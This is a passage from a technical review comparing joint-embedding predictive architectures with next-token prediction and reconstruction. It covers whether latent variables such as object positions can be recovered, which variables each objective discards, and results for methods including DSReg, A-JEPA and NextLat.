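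The true variables in these worlds are independent, so the correlation that Joshi and colleagues warn about can't have inflated the MCC. But the variables are also Gaussian by design. For 3DShapes, which varies colours, scale, shape and orientation, the researchers drew Gaussian variables and mapped them onto the available settings. They haven't yet tested DSReg on a physical robot.

Separating the variables depends heavily on the encoder. Zheng and colleagues attribute DSReg's low score on dSprites to LeJEPA, which had not recovered the variables linearly. An older criterion for sparse ICA, applied to the same estimated derivatives, scored 0.57 on dSprites, only slightly below DSReg. On 3DShapes, the older criterion scored 0.76 and DSReg scored 0.92.

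### Two objects that roam the whole frame

When each object stays in its own lane, it affects its own set of pixels. On a real table, the cup and the knife could each be anywhere, so every pixel would respond to the cup in some scenes and to the knife in others. Both footprints would then cover the entire image, and Structural Diversity would not hold. Even a single object that can move freely is a problem, because its horizontal and vertical positions affect the same pixels.

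In the lane scenes and the control tasks, Zheng and colleagues fit the rotation to pooled pixels, which are averages over blocks of the image. Pooling doesn't restore the condition, because both objects can appear in every block. Colour could help if the model receives separate colour channels. On a black table, a pure red cup changes only the red channel and a pure blue knife changes only the blue one, wherever they are. But the cup's horizontal and vertical positions would still share a footprint.

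The algorithm may still succeed where the theorem gives no guarantee, because the theorem counts a dependency if it occurs in any scene, whereas the algorithm adds up the dependencies scene by scene. Suppose that in one scene, moving the cup changes ten pixels by one unit each, and moving the knife changes ten others by the same amount. The sum is 20 for the true variables and 28.3 for a 45-degree mixture of them. If the objects rarely overlap, and the neighbours used in each regression are close enough together, the average over scenes is still smaller for the true variables.

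Whether the two coordinates of a single object can be separated depends on the object's shape. Moving a square sideways changes pixels along its left and right edges, and moving it up or down changes pixels along its top and bottom edges, so the algorithm can tell the two directions apart. It can't do this for a round object, because the sum is the same for every rotation of the coordinates.

PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block around a shared surface, provides some indirect evidence. DSReg started from a random rotation of the true state and reduced the error from 1.45 to 1.10 for a controller that could use only a few coordinates. The new coordinates were therefore better for control, but DSReg may not have fully separated the agent from the block. In dSprites, a single shape moves around the image, so shared footprints may also have contributed to the low score there.

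### Actions with separate effects

Actions can separate variables even when their footprints coincide. In *I Act Therefore I Am*, Liu and colleagues assume that each latent variable's next value depends on the current state, the action and its own independent noise. Their learner minimises

−E[log p(next representation | current representation, action)] − λH,

where H is the entropy of the representation, a measure of how widely it spreads. The first term rewards accurate prediction, and the second prevents collapse.

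With d latent variables, the theorem requires 2d + 1 actions with sufficiently different effects. For each variable, take the logarithm of the probability density of its next value, and compute the first and second derivatives with respect to that value. This gives 2d numbers per action. The differences between a reference action and the other 2d actions must be linearly independent. If the next value s is Gaussian with mean m and variance v, the two derivatives are

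−(s − m)/v and −1/v.

For the cup and knife, five actions are enough: leave both alone, push the cup, push the knife, shake the cup and shake the knife. A push changes only one object's mean, while a shake changes only one object's variance. Shaking therefore stretches the cloud of possible next states along that object's axis, as the busier days did in the time-contrastive example. Pushes alone can't satisfy the condition, however many there are, because the second derivative depends only on the variance.

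If the condition holds, each learned coordinate is an invertible function of one latent variable. The states needn't be Gaussian, and two objects may move over the same pixels as long as the image still reveals where both are. But the objective itself may prevent this separation when the variables are correlated. Liu and colleagues confine the representation to a unit cube and analyse encoders that reach the objective's lower bound. For λ above 1, the representation can reach this bound only by filling the cube evenly, which makes its coordinates independent. If the cup and knife tend to move together, an encoder that gives each its own coordinate can't reach the bound for λ above 1, but this problem doesn't arise at λ = 1.

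In practice, the researchers replace the entropy term with a contrastive loss and call the resulting model A-JEPA. In simulations, its MCC rose from 0.86 with five distinct actions to 0.96 with fifty. The simulated worlds had five to ten latent variables, and the theorem requires more than five actions even for three, so recovery seems to degrade gradually when there are fewer actions than the theorem requires. Recovery also got worse when actions could change only the means or only the variances. Hiding some of the observed coordinates lowered the MCC from 0.96 to 0.53.

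They also compared A-JEPA with two other action-conditioned JEPAs, LeWorldModel and PLDM, in four visual control tasks. A-JEPA had the highest MCC in every task. In one task, a nonlinear decoder could recover the variables from PLDM's representation with an R² of 0.989, but its MCC was only 0.485, so the variables were present but mixed. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of varied actions, because A-JEPA also has a different loss and predictor. In a task like PushT, where the agent moves the block by touching it, correlation between the two positions could also inflate the MCC.

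In a final test, Liu and colleagues trained the models on videos of three types of robot and tested them on two other types. A-JEPA predicted its own representations 20 steps ahead with an R² above 0.90, while the other models' predictions deteriorated much more. This score compares each model's predictions with the output of its own encoder, so a model whose encoder kept only easily predicted information would also score well.

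### Sparse codes

Two other JEPA variants try to make the representation itself sparse, so that only a few coordinates are active for each input. Rectified LpJEPA, which Kuang and colleagues introduced in 2026, replaces SIGReg's Gaussian target with one in which most coordinates are exactly zero and the rest are positive. Zheng and colleagues point out that this target, unlike a Gaussian, changes when we rotate the representation.

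That doesn't determine which variables the coordinates represent. In LeJEPA's Gaussian world, we can rotate the latent variables and then reshape each coordinate to match the target. Every rotation gives the same distribution and alignment loss. By this objective, a coordinate that is active when the cup is far to the right is therefore no better than one that is active when (a + b)/√2 is large.

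SparseJEPA, by Hartman and Varshney (2025), penalises groups of coordinates and comes with a proof that grouping reduces the total statistical dependence among them. Reducing dependence doesn't identify individual variables either, because the coordinates of a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction remain independent under any rotation.

### What could work for token-trained models

ICA can be applied directly to the final layer of a language model. Next-token training doesn't force that layer to be Gaussian, so in this respect a language model is a better candidate for ICA than LeJEPA. But the modest improvement for Pythia is evidence that two models agree, not that ICA recovered concepts. To claim that it did, we would also need a reason to believe that the final layer is a linear mixture of independent concepts.

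DSReg is harder to apply to text, because tokens are discrete and have no derivatives. We could use token log-odds as the observations, but they are exactly linear in the final layer, so the no-cancellation condition fails wherever they depend on two or more variables. Earlier work on linear mixtures offers a substitute that requires any two footprints to differ in at least two observed variables. For a model trained with cross-entropy on images, the pixels are still available as observations. If its representation is linear in independent latent variables, as Reizinger and colleagues prove for classifiers under strong assumptions, we could apply DSReg to it as we would to LeJEPA.

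Varied actions are a property of the data, so either objective could use them. A network can be trained to predict which action an agent took with the same cross-entropy loss as a language model. Time-contrastive learning similarly trains a network to predict which time segment a sample came from. However, the theorem for A-JEPA covers prediction of a continuous representation and doesn't apply to next-token prediction. Most text also doesn't record actions that change one concept and leave the others unchanged.

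## Which variables does each objective keep, and which does it discard?

A rotation or a linear probe can separate variables that the encoder has mixed, but neither can recover a variable that it has dropped. Most of the recovery theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the representation has as many coordinates as there are latent variables and that the variables are about equally predictable. Real scenes contain more variables than a representation has room for. When Klindt and colleagues gave LeJEPA four coordinates for eight equally predictable variables, the theory didn't predict which ones it would keep. Theory and experiments show more clearly which variables are kept when some are easier to predict than others.

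### A static background can crowd out a moving object

Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, trained JEPAs on 17-frame videos of a dot moving around a square. They placed random noise or photographs behind the dot, and this background either changed every frame or stayed the same for the whole video. They fitted a linear probe for the dot's position.

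The JEPAs represented the dot well when the background was changing but failed when it was fixed, whether they used VICReg or a contrastive loss to prevent collapse. A model trained to reconstruct the pixels represented the dot well with both kinds of background, unless the background was very bright compared with the dot.

The failure occurs because the encoder can minimize the total loss by copying a few values of the background noise and ignoring everything else, including the dot. These values don't change within a video, so the prediction error is zero. They differ between videos and are independent of one another, so VICReg's penalties on low variance and correlated coordinates are also zero. A developer who checks only for collapse would not notice the failure, because the representation varies as much as it should.

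Sobal and colleagues suggest that a JEPA trained on dash-cam video might similarly learn cloud patterns instead of traffic, but they tested only the dot. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) describes the same pattern in the video game Pong, where a JEPA encoded the slowly changing score and suppressed the ball. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure in fast-moving environments, called "physical representation laziness", that occurs even when SIGReg prevents collapse.

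### Why deep JEPAs suppress noisy features

Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024) worked out how a preference for predictable features develops during training in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*. In a model simple enough to solve exactly, they compared a masked autoencoder, which predicts the target's pixels, with a JEPA that uses a stop-gradient. The encoder is a chain of L linear layers, and each feature of the context predicts only the same feature of the target.

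Two numbers describe a feature. Its covariance λ measures how strongly its values in the context and the target vary together, in absolute terms. Its regression coefficient ρ is λ divided by the feature's variance in the context, so noise in the context lowers it. A bright, flickering glint can have a large λ and a small ρ. If w is the strength with which the encoder represents a feature, then under special starting conditions w grows at the rate

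JEPA: λw^(3 − 1/L) − (λ/ρ)w³

Reconstruction: λw^(2 − 1/L) − (λ/ρ)w³.

The JEPA's growth term has an extra factor of w because its target is the encoder's own output. A feature that the encoder represents weakly is also weak in the target, so there is little to gain from predicting it. In reconstruction, the target has its full size from the start.

Setting the rates to zero gives the final strengths, ρ^L for the JEPA and ρ^(L/(L+1)) for reconstruction. With five layers, they are as follows.

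| Regression coefficient ρ | JEPA | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.56 |

The JEPA represents the cleaner feature 19 times as strongly as the noisier one, compared with 1.6 times for reconstruction. The JEPA's ratio increases with more layers.

The two objectives also learn features in different orders. Both learn features with a large λ sooner, but a deep JEPA also learns features with a large ρ sooner. When Littwin and colleagues simulated features whose ρ fell as their λ rose, reconstruction learned the features with the largest λ first, and the JEPA learned them in the opposite order. The effect of ρ on speed depends on the starting weights and can be small. For a five-layer encoder with a starting strength of 0.00001, their formula implies that a JEPA takes only about 13% longer to learn a feature with ρ = 0.5 than one with the same λ and ρ = 0.9.

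In a noiseless linear model, a probe can still read a feature with a strength of 0.03 perfectly by multiplying the signal by 32. The information can be lost when training stops early or when other variation is much larger than the signal. The result doesn't apply directly to LeJEPA, which has no stop-gradient and pushes all directions of the representation towards equal variance. For regularizers of that kind, *Understanding Feature Learning Dynamics in Isotropic Regularizers via BHEP Statistics* derives a different effect, in which the features that train first delay the later ones by weakening the force that drives them.

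### Strong and weak nuisances

Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, asked which objective is better at discarding irrelevant variation. In their reconstruction model, a linear network restores an image from an altered copy. In their joint-embedding model, which amounts to the alignment loss with whitening, a linear encoder gives two altered copies of an image similar representations and keeps the coordinates uncorrelated, with unit variance.

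They solved both problems in closed form. If the alterations, or augmentations, affect each component of the data separately, each solution ranks the components by a score and keeps as many of the top ones as it has coordinates. For a component with variance s across the data, to which the augmentation adds variance t, the scores are

reconstruction: s / √(s + t)

joint embedding: s / (s + t).

The joint-embedding score is the share of the component's variance that comes from the data rather than from the augmentation. It doesn't depend on how large the component is, but the reconstruction score does, because a larger component contributes more to the pixel error.

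Suppose the cup's position has variance 1 and the augmentation adds 0.25. The position then scores 0.89 for reconstruction and 0.8 for joint embedding. An encoder with one coordinate can keep either the cup's position or the lighting, but not both. The table shows how much variance the augmentation must add to the lighting before the encoder keeps the cup's position.

| Variance of the lighting | Reconstruction | Joint embedding |
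|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | none | 0.06 |
| 9 | 92 | 2.25 |

Reconstruction needs less help from augmentation than joint embedding does when the nuisance is weak, but more when it is strong. With one important variable, the switch happens when the nuisance's variance equals that variable's. Van Assel and colleagues also prove that unlimited data can't make up for a badly chosen augmentation under either objective, although it can in supervised learning.

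They then tested trained image networks on photographs with increasing amounts of noise, blur and pixelation. From the mildest to the most severe level, the accuracy of a linear probe for the object's class fell on average by 25% for a masked autoencoder, 11% for DINO and 12% for BYOL, the last two being joint-embedding methods. This agrees with the theory, but the methods also use different augmentations, and object class is only one of the variables an auditor might want to read.

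The scores do not show which components matter. A small knife that the augmentation does not change might have a variance of only 0.04. It would then score a perfect 1 for joint embedding but 0.2 for reconstruction, so latent prediction would be much more likely to keep it.

### A predictable shadow and an unpredictable warning lamp

Suppose the robot's camera also sees the shadow of a branch swaying outside the window, and a lamp that turns red whenever someone's hand is near the knife. The shadow is irrelevant. Its position follows a standard Gaussian distribution, with a correlation of 0.95 between consecutive frames. The lamp is red in half of all frames, and its colour in one frame is independent of its colour in the next.

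The encoder has to produce white coordinates (uncorrelated, each with variance 1), and a predictor forecasts each one. The lowest possible mean squared error for the shadow is 1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10. The lamp is scored as +1 or −1, and its best forecast is always 0, which gives an error of 1. An encoder with only one coordinate therefore keeps the shadow and discards the lamp.

Adding a second coordinate doesn't make the encoder keep the lamp because, as with the cup and the faster-moving knife, the encoder can fill that coordinate with a nonlinear function of the more predictable variable. The second Hermite polynomial of the shadow's position has an error of 0.19, and the third has an error of 0.26. The error stays below 1 for every degree, so encoding the lamp never gives a lower loss as long as the encoder can compute another function of the shadow.

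In *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, Pendharkar (2026) tested a JEPA on images of 12 × 12 pixels with a predictable pattern of moving waves in the background. A patch of 3 × 3 pixels in one corner showed a random bit that determined which action earned a reward. A linear probe predicted the bit from the JEPA's representation with an accuracy of 0.51, where guessing gives 0.50. Increasing the representation from 16 to 1,024 coordinates raised the accuracy only to 0.56. The representation hadn't collapsed, since it still varied in about 40 effective dimensions. The accuracy was 1.00 for a model trained to reconstruct the image.

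Unpredictability may not fully explain the loss of the patch. Pendharkar also tested patches that the agent's action controlled and gave the predictor that action. The predictor could in principle forecast the patch, but the probe scored 0.51. The rich background may have left the small patch with too little influence on training. In a second environment, a JEPA did learn the patch perfectly when the patch never changed.

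Reconstruction kept the bit because the bit was part of the image the model had to reproduce. Predicting the pixels of the next frame would not have required the model to keep it, because the present bit doesn't help predict the next one. So part of the difference comes from whether the target is the present or the future, not from whether the model predicts pixels or representations.

### When an unpredictable variable is worth keeping

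A warning lamp usually affects what happens next. Suppose the robot raises its arm one frame after the lamp turns red and lowers it one frame after the lamp turns green. The lamp's color is still unpredictable, but an encoder that keeps it can predict the arm's movement.

Levy and colleagues argue that a JEPA therefore selects variables as a set. They conclude that an ideally trained encoder keeps the set S that maximizes

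I(S now; S at the next step),

the mutual information between the set's present and next values, among the sets that fit the representation. To see how this works, replace the shadow with a standby light that is either on or off and switches on 2.5% of steps, and suppose there is room for two bits.

| Variables kept | Information about their own next values |
|---|---|
| Lamp and arm | 1.00 bits |
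| Standby light and arm | 0.83 bits |
| Standby light and lamp | 0.83 bits |

An encoder can predict the arm only if it also keeps the lamp, and the lamp is useful only for predicting the arm. Keeping both is better than keeping the standby light, even though the standby light is the only one of the three that can be predicted from itself alone. A richer nuisance variable with two bits of predictable detail could still displace both the arm and the lamp.

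Each image in the experiment contained two photographs and a light. One photograph changed at every step, and with probability q the light determined which one. As Levy and colleagues raised q, a probe read the light's colour more accurately, even though the next colour remained random. In another test, the images contained two unrelated pairs of photographs. Making one pair more predictable worsened the representation of the other, whose behaviour hadn't changed. An auditor therefore can't assume that a variable is still represented after a developer adds an unrelated camera or sensor to the training data.

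These encoders had only three coordinates, and the tests show the direction of each effect but not its size in a large model. The theory also assumes that a lower prediction error means less uncertainty about the next representation. But the training loss is a squared error, which depends on how strongly the encoder represents a variable, whereas mutual information doesn't. An encoder could store the lamp very faintly, adding almost nothing to the squared error, and still use it to predict the arm.

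### Using a second task to protect a variable

If developers know which variable matters, they can add a second task that needs it. In *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) study a setup where a second network has to compute some function p of the observation, such as the reward, from the representation. They assume that the world is deterministic and that both the prediction loss and the loss on p reach zero. Under these assumptions, they prove that two observations must have different representations if p differs between them now, or would differ after the same sequence of actions.

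The proof starts with two observations that share a representation. The second network gives both the same value of p, so their true values must be equal. The predictor also gives them the same next representation after any action, so p must agree at the next step too, and by the same argument at every later step. Two observations for which p ever differs must therefore have different representations.

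To test this, Yu and colleagues used images containing zero to eight objects, with actions that added or removed one. The reward was 1 for one particular count and 0 for all others. If that count is four, images with two and six objects both have a reward of 0, but adding two objects to each gives four and eight, and only four has a reward of 1. The theorem therefore predicts at least nine distinct representations from a reward with only two values, and the trained encoder did form nine clusters. Training with the prediction loss alone caused complete collapse, and training with the reward alone separated the counts only coarsely.

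The guarantee is only that representations differ. The difference may be small, and a linear probe may not detect it. The guarantee also doesn't require the encoder to discard anything. During training, the nine clusters sometimes spread into large blobs, and the published plots show them at their most compact.

A little supervision may be enough in practice. When Pendharkar trained a JEPA to predict the reward as well, the probe's accuracy for the random bit rose to 0.77 with reward labels on 2% of the steps and to 1.00 with labels on 5%. The encoder still dropped patches that didn't affect the reward. Training it to infer the agent's action, the approach behind *Sensorimotor World Models*, didn't help when the actions were random, because they contained no information about the bit. All these remedies require someone to know in advance what the model should keep, or to have a signal that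 depends on it.

### What next-token prediction has to keep

We can learn little about language models from these comparisons with reconstruction. Littwin and colleagues and Van Assel and colleagues both measure reconstruction by squared error, which gives more weight to variables that change many pixels by a large amount. Cross-entropy doesn't weight tokens this way, so the loss is the same for "red" as for "the" if the model gave both the same probability. However, the data fix the target in both pixel reconstruction and token prediction.

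For next-token prediction we can calculate the cost of forgetting. If a model keeps only r(x) from the context x, its lowest possible average loss rises by

I(next token; x | r(x)),

the information about the next token that was in the context but not in r(x). If this is zero, the model can discard the rest for free.

Suppose the robot's log records the lamp's colour and then what the robot did. After "red" the next entry is "stopped" 99% of the time, and after "green" it is "moved" 99% of the time. A model that keeps the colour has an average loss of 0.06 at that entry, and one that discards it has a loss of 0.69. A JEPA can avoid the equivalent loss by dropping both the lamp and the arm from its representation, but a language model can't because "stopped" is still in the log and the model has to predict it.

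If such an entry occurs only once in 10,000 tokens, however, forgetting the lamp raises the average loss by just 0.00006. A model with limited capacity or training might reduce its loss more by learning other patterns, so next-token training can also fail to preserve information about a rare hazard. If nothing later in the log depends on the colour, next-token training provides no more incentive to retain it than latent prediction does. The model also can't represent a hand near the knife if the log contains no trace of one.

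What an auditor finds also depends on which layer they probe. If the next word would be equally likely after "red" and "green", the results of Marconato and colleagues imply that the effective part of the final layer is identical in both cases. The colour may still be present in earlier layers, which also supply information for predicting later words. Keeping anything that changes the probability of any later token improves the model's predictions over a whole text, which is the idea behind belief states. An auditor who probes only the final layer could therefore conclude that the model has lost the lamp's colour, even though the model uses it one word later to predict "stopped".

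## What do direct comparisons of the two objectives show?

Ideally, we would train two models with the same architecture, robot logs and amount of computation, one to predict tokens and the other to predict representations. We would then fit the same probes to the same layer of both. If the probes recovered the warning lamp's colour more accurately from one model, and repeated runs with different random seeds ruled out chance, only the objective could explain the difference.

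Few studies come close to a direct comparison of the two objectives. Klindt and colleagues' test on ImageNet-X photographs matched the architecture, data and schedule of three encoders, but all three learn from representations. The theory of Van Assel and colleagues compares latent prediction with reconstruction under squared error, not with token prediction. Several studies of text add latent prediction to a language model that still predicts tokens, so they don't compare one objective against the other.

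### Latent prediction alone on text

Dinh and Vo's *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) comes fairly close to a direct comparison. They trained several encoders on 3 million English sentences with the same tokenizer and backbone network, froze them, and tested how well their representations supported classification. BERT predicts tokens, but it predicts masked words rather than the next word. T-JEPA predicts the representations of masked words. Three other methods, VICReg, Barlow Twins and BYOL, train the encoder to produce similar representations for two masked copies of a sentence. VICReg and Barlow Twins also penalise redundant coordinates, while BYOL relies on a predictor and a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

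| Encoder | Film reviews, positive or negative | Sentence pairs, three possible relations |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 81.9% | 59.7% |
| Barlow Twins | 64.3% | 45.6% |
| VICReg | 63.1% | 43.9% |
| BYOL | 50.2% | 34.3% |
| T-JEPA | 50.0% | 33.3% |

T-JEPA's F1 score on the reviews was 66.7, the same as a classifier would get by calling every review positive. Its encoder had collapsed, so its score doesn't show how readable a latent predictor's variables would be if training had succeeded. The results for VICReg and Barlow Twins are more informative, and BERT beat both by a wide margin.

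Dinh and Vo blame the ambiguity of language. If the log contains "the cup is on the" and the next word is masked, "left" and "right" may be equally likely. The best prediction under squared error is the midpoint between their two representations. The remaining error is a quarter of the squared distance between them, so moving them together reduces it. Cross-entropy doesn't favor this, because a model can give each word a probability of 0.5 and keep their representations distinct. In an image, the surrounding pixels usually leave less doubt about a missing patch.

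To support this account, Dinh and Vo trained T-JEPA on 100,000 sentences and an image JEPA on 100,000 photographs. T-JEPA's targets were already hard to predict early in training, well before its representation collapsed. Just before the collapse, the estimated variance of the target given its context was about twice as large for text as for images (0.0116 against 0.0059). But the two estimates measure different things, because they sampled words that could fill the gap in the text but altered the masked region itself in the images.

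Results from the other methods also suggest that protection against collapse matters at least as much as ambiguity. When Dinh and Vo replaced words instead of masking them, BYOL's accuracy on the reviews rose from 50.2% to 61.8%, as their account predicts, but VICReg and Barlow Twins did slightly better with masking. None of the encoders in this comparison used SIGReg, and Dinh and Vo argue that SIGReg wouldn't guarantee a good representation of text because it controls only the overall distribution of representations, not how well the context predicts each one.

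### Neither loss guarantees the other

In *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, Hong (2026) works out what a low loss on one objective implies about the other. The analysis is purely theoretical and uses three quantities: the cross-entropy for the next token, the squared error in predicting the next representation, and the squared error after a predictor has run for H steps on its own outputs.

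A collapsed model can have a low latent loss and still predict tokens badly, and Hong shows how large the gap between the two losses can be. Suppose a log repeats a fixed cycle of 50,000 different words. A model that keeps track of the last word has a token loss of zero. A collapsed model has a latent loss of zero, but its token loss is at least log 50,000, or about 10.8.

A model can have a low token loss even if its future representations are hard to predict. Suppose a log records tosses of a fair coin as "left" or "right". A model that always gives each word a probability of 0.5 has the lowest possible token loss. Suppose one coordinate of its representation also counts how many more times "left" has occurred than "right", and the unembedding gives that coordinate no weight. The count goes up or down by 1 at random, so a predictor that uses only the current representation can do no better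 than predict no change. Its squared error is 1 after one step and, on average, H after H steps. Hong proves the same result for any random walk in a "null direction", meaning a direction that has no effect on token scores.

The drift in this example doesn't harm the text, because the count still has no effect on the unembedding's output. It could matter in systems that feed a hidden vector back into the model instead of producing a word. It also matters to an auditor, who could find a perfectly readable count in a model whose predictions never use it.

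An auditor also can't rank two language models by their latent losses alone. Hong points out that rescaling the representation can change the latent loss while a matching change to the unembedding keeps the token probabilities the same.

### Combining the objectives: paired text and code

Training on both losses avoids the collapse in the example, because a collapsed model would predict tokens badly. LLM-JEPA, which Huang, LeCun and Balestriero introduced in 2025, uses both losses on pairs such as a request in English and the code that carries it out. According to the survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), LLM-JEPA treats the two as views of the same content and trains the representation of one to predict that of the other. For example, the representations of "list every cup on the table" and the matching database query should end up close together. The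 survey reports significant improvements over ordinary fine-tuning in writing regular expressions, solving arithmetic problems and querying databases.

LLM-JEPA needs paired data, which most text lacks. *Semantic Step Prediction* (2026) mentions a later method, STP, designed to remove this requirement. Pu, Fan and Lian (2026) add in *ER-JEPA* that strong alignment between views doesn't necessarily lead to accurate or stable predictions. They improve on LLM-JEPA by also training on stored earlier pairs.

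Training that brings paired points together still allows the representation to be rotated, as in LeJEPA. Better database queries are therefore weak evidence that an auditor could read any individual variable more easily.

### NextLat and belief states

Next-Latent Prediction, or NextLat, needs no pairs. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, train a language model together with a small second network, the dynamics model. Let r_t be the final-layer representation after t tokens. The dynamics model receives r_t and the token that actually came next, and has to predict r_{t+1}. The full loss is

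token cross-entropy + λ₁ × latent error + λ₂ × KL divergence.

The latent error is the distance between the predicted and actual r_{t+1}, with a stop-gradient on the actual one. The KL divergence compares the token probabilities that the two vectors produce. The dynamics model can also run for d steps during training, with every step scored. After training, the language model works without the dynamics model.

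The warning lamp example shows why the extra loss changes what the final layer contains. Suppose the log always has the word "then" after the colour, as in "red then stopped" and "green then moved". Next-token training alone allows the final layer to omit the colour until the model reaches "then" and retrieves it from earlier layers. With NextLat, the representations after "then" must still differ, because the model has to predict "stopped" in one case and "moved" in the other. The dynamics model must compute each of these representations from the previous one and the word "then", which is the same in both cases, so it can succeed only if the representations after "red" and "green" already differ.

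Teoh and colleagues prove that, if both predictions are exact, r_t is a belief state, meaning that it contains everything in the past text that helps predict the whole future. The proof works backwards from the end of a text with T tokens:

1. r_{T−1} gives the correct probabilities for the last token, because next-token prediction is exact.
2. r_{T−2} gives the correct probabilities for the token before it. For each possible token, the dynamics model computes r_{T−1}, which gives the correct probabilities for the last token.
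3. The same step works from any position, so every r_t determines the probabilities of all the remaining tokens.

One-step prediction (d = 1) is enough for the theorem. Next-token prediction alone is not, as the lamp example shows.

A belief state contains all the information needed for prediction, but it may also contain information that isn't needed. In the coin-toss example, NextLat's dynamics model receives each new token, so it can update the count of tosses exactly, and keeping the count doesn't increase its loss. Even the complete text so far would meet the definition of a belief state. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the compact representation in the paper's title, and evidence for compactness has to come from experiments.

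The guarantee also doesn't determine how the representation arranges the information. Marconato and colleagues showed that the token loss determines the part that affects the next token, up to multiplication by a matrix. The spiral could still distort the rest, because a flexible enough dynamics model can compensate for it, just as a JEPA's predictor can. So for information about later tokens, the guarantee provides only the weakest level of recovery.

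### Testing a model's map of Manhattan

Teoh and colleagues tested NextLat on taxi routes in Manhattan, using data and measures from Vafa, Chen and colleagues' *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). Each route has a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. The street map has 4,580 intersections, and the true state at any moment is the current intersection and the destination.

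Checking that the next direction is legal is a weak test of whether a model knows the map, because two different states may allow the same next moves and differ only in what is possible many moves later. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs tall, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

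They therefore propose tests of longer continuations. The sequence compression test takes two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The sequence distinction test takes two different states and checks whether the model correctly identifies which continuations are possible from only one of them. A third test replaces some of the model's turns with other legal turns and measures how often it still completes a valid route.

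A language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on random taxi routes, almost always predicted legal turns. A linear probe on its last layer identified the current intersection 99% of the time, and the model scored at least 0.99 on distinction, which measures whether it tells different states apart. But it scored only 0.50 on compression, because for half of the states its predictions also depended on how the taxi had got there.

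The test is strict, because a pair of routes fails if the model allows any continuation after one route but not the other. Vafa and colleagues count a turn as allowed if its probability exceeds 0.01, so a pair would fail if the same turn had a probability of 0.011 after one route and 0.009 after the other. They also report results with other thresholds and rules. The incoherence does affect navigation, since only 74% of the model's routes were valid when random detours replaced three quarters of the turns. A smaller model trained only on shortest routes scored 0.10 on compression, and none of its routes were valid once detours replaced half of the turns.

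Teoh and colleagues trained their models on the random routes for six passes through the data. They compared ordinary next-token training with NextLat and two ways of predicting several tokens. Multi-token prediction uses a separate output module for each later token, while joint prediction also takes into account the tokens in between. All three alternatives predicted eight steps beyond the next token.

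| Objective | Sequence compression | Effective rank | Valid routes with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85% |
| Multi-token | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95% |
| Joint multi-token | 0.32 | 215.8 | 87% |
| NextLat | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95% |

NextLat had the best score or tied for it on every measure. But multi-token prediction, which has no latent loss, matched NextLat's full improvement on detours and achieved about 95% of its drop in effective rank. Only the gain in compression was specific to NextLat. It was 0.06 over next-token training, and the table has no error bars. The multi-token model also had substantially more parameters than the others.

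Effective rank measures how many directions the representation uses. To compute it, Teoh and colleagues divide each singular value of a matrix of representations by the sum of all of them, then take the exponential of the entropy of the results. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Teoh and colleagues treat a low effective rank as a sign of a compact world model, since a street map is simple.

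A low rank doesn't make a representation easier to interpret. A representation of the cup and knife positions has the same rank whether each position has its own coordinate or a rotation mixes them. A nearly collapsed encoder also has a low rank, close to 1. A high rank can even help an auditor. A representation with a separate coordinate for every intersection could have a rank in the thousands and would be very easy to read.

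### Probes, reasoning and larger models

Teoh and colleagues' experiment on short stories is closer to what an auditor would want to know. They trained models on 2.7 million synthetic stories, froze the models, and fitted 20 linear probes to the final layer, one for the next token and one for each of the 19 after it. Probes on the NextLat model matched those on the ordinarily trained model for the next token and gave the best predictions 20 tokens ahead. Multi-token and joint prediction made next-token probes worse, and their probes got sharply worse at predicting more distant tokens.

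The probe results are direct evidence that NextLat makes more information about the future linearly readable, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. If the lamp's colour changes the wording of a story ten words later, the colour is probably easier to find in the final layer of a NextLat model than in that of a token-prediction model. But the probes predicted tokens, not named variables such as a character's location, so the better predictions could come from many small clues without any one variable having a clear direction.

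An arithmetic task helps separate the effect of the latent target from that of looking further ahead. The models had to combine four numbers to produce a given result. With d = 1, accuracy was 33.1% for next-token training, 39.2% for multi-token prediction and 54.8% for NextLat. NextLat's accuracy fell to 50.7% without its KL term and to 38.2% without its latent error, so predicting the representation itself accounts for most of the gain. When the models looked eight steps ahead (d = 8), multi-token prediction reached 57.3% and NextLat 58.7%, so predicting enough tokens can apparently teach much the same skill.

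The benefit was small in ordinary language modelling. Teoh and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 58.82% with next-token training, 58.79% with one-step NextLat and 59.21% with two-step NextLat. The two-step model was slightly worse at predicting the next token, with a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of 10.88, compared with 10.52 for next-token training.

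At this scale, the dynamics model did learn enough to propose several tokens for the main model to check at once, which made text generation up to 3.3 times faster. On Wikipedia text, the main model accepted an average of 4.6 proposed tokens at a time, although training had used only two steps. Near the end of training, the latent error rose while the proposals kept improving. Teoh and colleagues suggest that the scale or shape of the representation may have changed, which fits Hong's warning against reading too much into the size of a latent loss.

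Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, independently tested NextLat on much smaller data sets. With 10 million words of training text, NextLat improved accuracy on a grammar test by 0.83 percentage points in matched runs. Changing the attention mechanism made a larger difference of about 2.5 points between the best models of each kind. With 100 million words, the two objectives' scores differed by 0.06 points for the same seed, while different seeds of the same objective differed by up to 1.03. NextLat models also predicted human reading times somewhat better at the smaller scale.

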